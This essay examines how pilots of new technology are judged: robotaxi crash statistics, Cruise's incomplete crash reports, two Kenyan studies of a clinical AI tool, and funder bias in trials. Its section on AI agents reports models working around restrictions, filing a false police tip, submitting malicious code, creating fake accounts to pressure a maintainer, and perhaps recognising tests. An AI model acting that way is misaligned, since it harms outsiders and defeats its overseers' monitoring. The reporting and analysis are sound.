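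The best argument for running a pilot before most people are comfortable with it is that people are poor judges of things they have never tried. Pew found that 93% of Americans had never ridden in a driverless car, and many have probably formed their opinion from the news. In February 2024, pictures of a burning Waymo in San Francisco spread around the world, while the many uneventful trips that week drew little attention. Only 7% of American adults say they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car. If cities had waited for a majority to feel that comfortable before allowing the cars, nobody could have found out whether the fear was justified.

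This is a strong argument for letting people try a technology before they make up their minds, especially about comfort and convenience. It is weaker for bystanders, who don't ride, and for objections unrelated to how the ride feels. It also supports Stilgoe and Cohen's point that if experience improves people's judgement, their judgement after the pilot should be able to stop the project.

A city could combine the two positions by agreeing in advance to a limited pilot with a fixed end date, then deciding whether to continue through a council vote or another process that includes non-riders. The service would end unless the city renewed it, so rejecting it would take no extra effort. The city can decide freely only if ending the service is still a real option. While the free shuttle rides were under way, Singapore announced measures to help taxi and private-hire drivers prepare for new roles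 in what the Straits Times commentary called "an autonomous future". Drivers will need that help if the shuttles stay, and it is kinder to plan it early. But a resident who hears about these measures during the trial could reasonably conclude that the decision has already been made.

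## Safety records published by the companies that run the systems

The company that runs a robotaxi service usually keeps the crash records outsiders would need to judge the cars' safety, and it decides how much to publish.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a system has run n times without causing a certain kind of harm, and every run carries the same small risk p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest risk that still fits the record is the one that would make it only 5% likely:

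(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 harmless runs, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3%.

About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average:

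n = 3 / (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

A single death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles, even if another driver caused the crash. The requirement also rises as roads get safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require about 303 million miles without a death.

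A small pilot can still find common faults. If a car brakes hard for no reason once every 10,000 miles, a pilot of 100,000 miles will almost certainly reveal it. But a car ten times as deadly as the average would have a 99% chance of finishing the same pilot without killing anyone.

Companies can get results sooner by counting injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common than deaths. This works if the system's rare, terrible failures become less frequent along with its ordinary ones. That is plausible for cars, but a car could avoid everyday collisions very well and still fail disastrously in an unfamiliar situation.

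### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance in the calculation above, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't say there were none. It counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

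Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By that measure, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (about 3, when human drivers would have had 58). They had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer that injured anyone. The figures include crashes that other people caused. The reductions in injury crashes vary by type:

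| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

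Waymo's researchers do this analysis themselves, using a method they have published in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the mileage by location, a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, and the data used for the neighbourhood adjustment.

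There are good reasons to take this record seriously even though it comes from the company. Federal rules require Waymo to report the crashes it counts, so it can't quietly leave out the bad ones without breaking the law. About four-fifths of the miles came after those covered by the 2025 paper, so Waymo couldn't have picked that method to suit most of its current results. The results have also been stable. When Waymo published an update at about 170 million miles, the reductions were 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbags and 82% for all injuries. (The same post mentioned medical professionals who see a "public health breakthrough" in such a record, so Waymo clearly uses these figures for promotion too.)

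Outsiders have reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the federal report on every crash involving a highly automated car from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on only two crashes.

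The IIHS study uses Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, so the study is not completely independent of the company. But Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage to produce a 68% reduction where none existed.

The study also found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, but this is weak evidence that their fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate in those areas, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none.

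### Objections to the comparison

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark, and two defensible benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo's figure allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure is an unadjusted police count for a wide area that includes Oakland.

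Comparing Waymo's current injury rates with the IIHS human rates gives reductions of 47% to 63% in the four cities, whereas Waymo's own benchmark gives 65% to 90%. The IIHS comparison is harder on Waymo because the company must report minor and alleged injuries that a human driver might never mention to the police. The two datasets also cover different years. Waymo's cars still have much lower injury rates than human drivers in this comparison, but the 82% figure is less precise than it looks.

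Another objection is that average human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison should include those people if a city wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, because they are on the road now. A different comparison is needed if the city expects robotaxis to replace professional taxi drivers, and Waymo says no public data exist for one. Newer human-driven cars are also safer than old ones. Waymo cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

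The comparison covers a limited range of roads and weather. Waymo excludes its freeway miles because it has too few, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The record therefore can't support claims about driving on freeways or through winter in snowy places such as Minnesota.

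Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, when a crash can't injure anyone inside them. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at comparable crashes from all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) and found that 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Waymo's strong reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Having fewer people in cars is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it out.

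The objection about reporting is harder to dismiss, because the companies write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions, then compared the results with the data in separate fields of the same company reports. At least 18 of 241 descriptions of injury crashes didn't mention the injury, and at least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the deployment. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions.

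Teoh and colleagues relied on these descriptions when they judged 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes too minor for most people to report. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06, but it would compare all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or 45%. An error that large seems unlikely, because the federal data mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes they excluded across all companies.

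### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla publishes much less about its robotaxis. Its safety page compares its driver-assistance software with a national average, but a human supervises that software. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and reported 14 crashes to regulators in roughly the first eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026).

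Tesla had not released its robotaxis' mileage, so outsiders had to guess it. Fortune (2026) estimated 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared this with a human average of one every 500,000 miles. The claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash eight times as often as people is unfair, because companies must report bumps that most drivers never would.

Waymo is a fairer comparison because it files reports under the same federal order. It had 372 driverless crashes in 50 million miles, or one every 134,000 miles, when the order's reporting threshold was even lower than it was for Tesla. Because Tesla had only 14 crashes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, which is still worse than Waymo's. This comparison depends on the 800,000-mile estimate for Tesla, which the company could settle by publishing its mileage.

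Tesla also kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed by then, according to Electrek. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote human operator was driving. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Those crashes count against Tesla's service but provide little evidence about its software, and nobody could have known that from the number of crashes alone.

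Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Tesla has since claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" safety incident. Ashok Elluswamy, the executive who testified about Tesla's 2016 film, said that any reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. The claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. Even if the record is perfect, the 3/n rule allows a true rate as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles. For deaths, the upper limit would be about 700 times the national rate.

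In November 2026, Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about whether its new Cybercab meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of those answers contains no information. Tesla may have given the regulator good answers, but the public cannot judge them.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

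California's Department of Motor Vehicles met Cruise the next day. The department later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly at some meetings.

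The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty.

The first impact was mostly another driver's fault, and a company could have described it truthfully and still made its car look blameless. The worst thing the car did came a few seconds later, when it pulled over with a person trapped underneath. Counts of common crashes are bad at predicting this kind of failure because it happens very rarely.

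### What mandatory reporting adds

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Companies can still file incomplete reports, as Cruise did, but they can be punished for it. The order also puts every company's crashes in one public database, so people knew about Tesla's 14 crashes even though Tesla did not want to publicize them.

The order's biggest omission is mileage. Companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drove, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The public therefore can't calculate a crash rate for any other company. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 crashes that a person might have reported to the police and Waymo had 89, but those numbers don't show which company was safer.

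Companies can also redact their descriptions, sometimes completely. Several companies may file reports on the same crash, and Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. The database doesn't distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives it advice, a distinction that mattered in Tesla's two crashes.

NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025. The change makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it also excludes hundreds of minor collisions, some of which could have given early warning of a fault. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. This would take little extra work, since the companies must already have the data.

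### AI agents on the open internet

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can affect outsiders without anyone noticing, whereas a car crash leaves damage and usually somebody who complains about it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

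In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The police had no obvious way to tell that the tip came from an AI company's test, so if Anthropic had not looked through its own records, quite possibly nobody would have known.

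Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing an embarrassing result. It had also disclosed in July that its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the test environment was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records.

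The results of such a review depend on what the company searches for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search of recent tests for cases of a model breaking out of a sealed environment. The search found none among the tests run with the company's own containment software, although models had exploited some mistakes in the setup. A search for escapes might not find a false tip sent by a model that had permission to use the internet.

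The 3/n rule assumes that someone notices every incident. If a monitor catches only a fraction d of them, finding none in n sessions gives an upper limit of 3/(d × n) on the incident rate. Finding none in 100,000 sessions with a monitor that catches one incident in ten therefore gives no lower a limit than finding none in 10,000 sessions with a perfect monitor. To estimate d, a company could plant fake incidents in its records and count how many the monitor finds. Anthropic's disclosures show that these incidents happen. To estimate how often, outsiders would need the number of comparable sessions and the share of incidents that the monitoring misses.

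### When the independent tester causes the incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do if someone misused them.

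AISI disclosed the incident a week later. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Unlike most disclosures of this kind, this one includes the number of runs reviewed, but the test was unusually permissive, so the figures don't give a rate for ordinary use.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In October, AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

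Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It could have blamed the missing safeguards, much as Meta blamed its stage demonstration. The two accounts make each other more believable, because the institute had no product to protect and the company had reason to point out any mistakes in the institute's account.

But AISI's independence did not protect the software maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test. An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to hide a bad result, but it can make the same mistakes when it connects a powerful model to the internet. AISI has since changed its evaluation procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

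Cutting off internet access would protect outsiders but make the tests less realistic. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often included the claim that they were being tested. The models may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test, and an artificial copy of the internet could make these explanations even harder to tell apart.

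## One clinical AI tool tested twice in Kenya

In 2025, researchers tested one medical AI tool twice within six months at the same chain of clinics in Kenya. The first study, funded by OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. The second, funded by the Gates Foundation, found no significant benefit for patients. Both results can be true, so the second study does not show that the first was wrong.

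The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and who often has no senior colleague to ask. As the clinical officer types up a visit, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. Clinical officers must acknowledge a red warning, but they can ignore the advice.

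### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. This gave the study a proper comparison group, which most of the pilots described so far lacked, although Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) call it a quality improvement study in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some clinicians left before the start, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The study covered 39,849 visits by the paper's count, but the two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because of two swapped digits.

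OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on the patient's history, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

During the first month, an induction period, Penda trained the clinicians and fixed problems such as slow responses. It didn't press anyone to follow the advice, and many clinicians ignored it. A red warning remained unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. In March, Penda began a campaign to raise uptake. Colleagues coached the clinicians every week, managers praised those who used the tool well, and Penda showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share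 of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

| Type of error | Reduction in the induction month | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The published headline figures, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, come from the campaign period. In the induction month, the reductions in both types of error were small enough to be due to chance. The campaign was aimed at clinicians with the tool, so the study measured the combined effect of the software and the coaching. Clinicians may also have taken more care because they knew managers were tracking their response to the warnings. Korom and colleagues are open about the campaign and call it crucial to the result. A clinic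 that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same improvement.

The physicians also judged the visits only from the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A clinician who asks about a symptom but doesn't write down the answer looks the same in the notes as one who never asked. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. But the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions, and better record-keeping is less likely to explain that.

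Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the physicians didn't know who had the tool, their disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one treatment error for every 13.9 patients, or about 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only about 4% said they weren't feeling better. Most of the errors evidently made little difference to how patients felt a week later, so even a real reduction in errors might barely change the share who don't feel better.

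Among patients who answered the phone, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of the outcome data were missing. Patients' behaviour also didn't reflect the quality of their care in the way one might expect. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

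Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered Penda's survey. All 36 said the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The survey was anonymous, but the clinicians had been coached and ranked for weeks, so they may have given the answers they thought were expected. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

### The randomised trial

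The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. It was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of patients instead of individuals, and each group was the patients of one clinical officer. PATH, a global health nonprofit, had set out the trial's aims in March in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), so it didn't design the trial in response to OpenAI's results, which came out in July.

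Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had the tool. The primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to answer the trial's main question, was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

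Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing who had used the tool. The assistants lost touch with more patients in the group with the tool (61 against 29), but this would matter only if those patients had fared far worse than the rest.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the data are also reasonably compatible with no effect.

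### Why the adjusted result favours the tool

The raw rate was slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted odds were better. This can happen when the two groups attend different clinics. Imagine two clinics, one of which treats sicker patients:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
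| Both clinics | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined result looks worse because most patients treated with the tool attended the clinic where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic.

The real groups were about as uneven as these. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. Differences between individual clinicians could have had a similar effect. The first study, which OpenAI paid for, avoided much of this problem by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe no such balancing, so the first study had the better design in this respect.

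Agweyu and colleagues used this kind of adjustment throughout, which was the right way to analyse such uneven groups. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is less impressive than it sounds because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The trial is weak evidence of a benefit because there were only 196 failures in all and the result changes direction when adjusted.

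The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more for every 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that clinicians could ignore. If 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer failures, a trial with the same allowance for differences between clinicians would need about 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

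PATH considered a bigger trial. Two outside academics calculated that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

### Notes, satisfaction and safety

The panel of Kenyan physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, with a median score of 4 out of 5. They never saw the software and didn't know which group they were in.

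During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and 6 died, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper's abstract includes the word "safe" to describe the tool, but its discussion section includes a warning that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. By the 3/n rule, with no tool-related events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600, or about 250 serious events a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused.

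### Did the trial expose a false claim?

The trial supports the first study's main claim, that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in their recorded decisions. In the trial, physicians whom OpenAI hadn't selected read different notes and also preferred those written with the tool.

The results for patients do not conflict either. Like the independent trial, Korom and colleagues found no significant difference, and their figures of 3.8% and 4.3% correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.88, well within the trial's range of 0.55 to 1.08. The trial's estimate of 0.77 is slightly more favourable to the tool.

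The trial may also have understated what the tool can do, because it tested ordinary use without a campaign. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, but clinicians fully followed it in only 195. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, while in the first study the tool had added more than three minutes. Clinicians in the trial may have spent less time acting on the advice, though the two studies may have measured time differently.

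Earlier use of the tool could also have narrowed the gap. In the first study, the share of visits that triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid common mistakes. Some of them may have joined the trial's comparison group days later and kept their better habits. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss how many clinicians this affected.

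The tool probably improves clinicians' decisions as well as their records, but its benefit to patients is unproven and likely to be modest. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and a better note may not help them.

The first study is easier to criticise for its emphasis. Its abstract gives the reductions in errors, the survey results and a projection that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year, but omits the lack of a significant difference for patients, which first appears in the introduction. The trial's abstract gives the patient result first. Still, there was a good scientific reason to measure errors, because they are common enough to study with a few thousand visits.

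### A sharper disagreement about safety

Two reviews of an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, differed much more. Penda's own team audited 100 of its responses and found none unsafe, a result that OpenAI repeated in its publicity. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), including 37 that raised major safety concerns. In 67 cases, the advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes, although follow-up found no patient who had been harmed.

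If 7.8% of responses were harmful by Penda's standards too, an audit of 100 would have had about a 0.03% chance of finding no harmful ones. But the standards probably differed. Penda gave each response one overall score, so a helpful answer with one bad suggestion might still have scored well, while the later panel was asked specifically about harmful recommendations. If Penda's team would have objected only to the major problems, its chance of finding none rises to about 8%. The comparison is a better argument for outside review than the trial is, but it can't show how much of the difference came from using different judges and how much from asking a different question. Penda staff also co-wrote the later review.

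### How the studies were publicised

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) said that clinicians using the tool "made fewer errors". The post disclosed OpenAI's funding and reported further down that the difference for patients wasn't significant, but it didn't mention the longer visits. It also said that such tools were starting to enter "the Overton window for responsible adoption", the range of ideas people consider acceptable. OpenAI used the study to argue for adoption as well as to report the findings.

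The same day, TIME published *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025), which left out the patient result. It quoted two outside experts who praised the study, Isaac Kohane and Ethan Goh. Both are thanked in the paper for giving feedback on it. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer and the study's first author, told Park: "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." Korom was also working on the trial, which had finished enrolling patients six days earlier, and some of them were still being followed up.

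The University of Birmingham's release on the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, also put the improvement in clinicians' decisions in its headline and left the lack of a significant difference for patients to the line below. In the same release, Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering."

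NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* asked in its full headline whether patients had benefited. It opened with a clinical officer who found a baby's heart defect after the tool prompted her to check his heart. That case shows how the tool can help, but not how often it does. The article then reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant, but didn't mention that the group with the tool had more failures. NPR did disclose that the Gates Foundation, which paid for the trial, also supports its global health reporting.

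By October 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) had presented the two studies together. It explained the most important difference between them, that one counted errors in records and the other followed patients. It also described the trial's AI Consult 2.0 as a separate system, but both studies tested version 2, and Agweyu and colleagues call the tools almost identical.

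Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, read the first study more cautiously in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Three months before the trial's results came out, Okumu warned against "premature celebration".

### Who held each role

The trial was independent of OpenAI, but it was not fully independent of Penda.

| Role | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
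|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation, with PATH as sponsor |
| Developer of the tool | Penda and its records supplier, using OpenAI's model | The same; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice |
| Who assigned clinicians | Penda | The trial's statistician |
| Who collected patient outcomes | Penda's staff | Research assistants from outside Penda |
| Who judged the notes | 108 physicians selected by OpenAI | Six Kenyan family physicians on an independent panel |
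| Who prepared the data | Penda | Two Penda staff and an outside researcher |
| Who analysed the results | Penda and OpenAI | Researchers in Nairobi and Birmingham |
| Who reviewed safety | Penda | A study physician, the panel and an independent safety board |
| Authors | 10 from Penda, 7 from OpenAI, 1 from Nairobi County | 15, including 3 from Penda |
| Public plan | No registration mentioned in the main text | Registered trial with a public protocol and analysis plan |

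Korom and his colleague Sarah Kiptinness, listed first and second on the first study, also co-wrote the trial paper and hold stock options in Penda. Korom helped to design the trial and prepare its data. People outside Penda phoned the patients, judged the failures and ran the analysis, which limited the effect this conflict of interest could have. OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication, and Penda had chosen its model before OpenAI offered any support.

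PATH also had an interest in the result. Mateen, who obtained the funding, told NPR that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. He still co-authored a paper whose main result was disappointing, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked. But the authors interpret some results in the tool's favour. Clinicians with the tool identified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%), and the authors suggest that the tool may have recognised some of these patients as already diabetic. That is possible, but the trial made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so the difference could also be due to chance.

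The funder, the main outcome, the coaching, the judges and the quality of follow-up all changed between the studies, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's involvement affected the first result. A better test would give the same notes to both panels of physicians, without telling either which clinicians had the tool. If OpenAI's panel saw a bigger improvement than the Kenyan panel, the choice of judges would be the likely reason. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release their 2,000 reviewed cases, with the ratings, within a year of publication, so OpenAI's panel could rate those cases too.

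## Whether paying for an evaluation changes its result

Drug and medical device trials allow a much larger comparison of funders than the two Kenyan studies do, because companies and public bodies have both paid for them for decades and most published reports name the funder.

### Thousands of drug and device trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 update from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combines 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

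Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). Their overall conclusions were 34% more likely to favour the product (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their combined result is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

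Cochrane found that company-funded studies were about as good as others at randomising patients, concealing the assignments, following people up and reporting all their outcomes, and better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. It still concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard checks can't explain. Those checks show whether researchers answered their question properly, but not whether they picked a convenient question, such as whether a new drug beats too weak a dose of an old one.

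Some of the bias also enters when researchers write up their results. In six papers that looked at this, conclusions matched results 17% less often in company-funded studies than in others.

At least part of the gap has an innocent explanation. Cochrane writes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but nobody assigned the sponsors at random. A company usually pays for a large trial only when earlier tests look promising, while a public body may pay for one because the evidence is doubtful. Companies would then get more good results even if every trial were fair.

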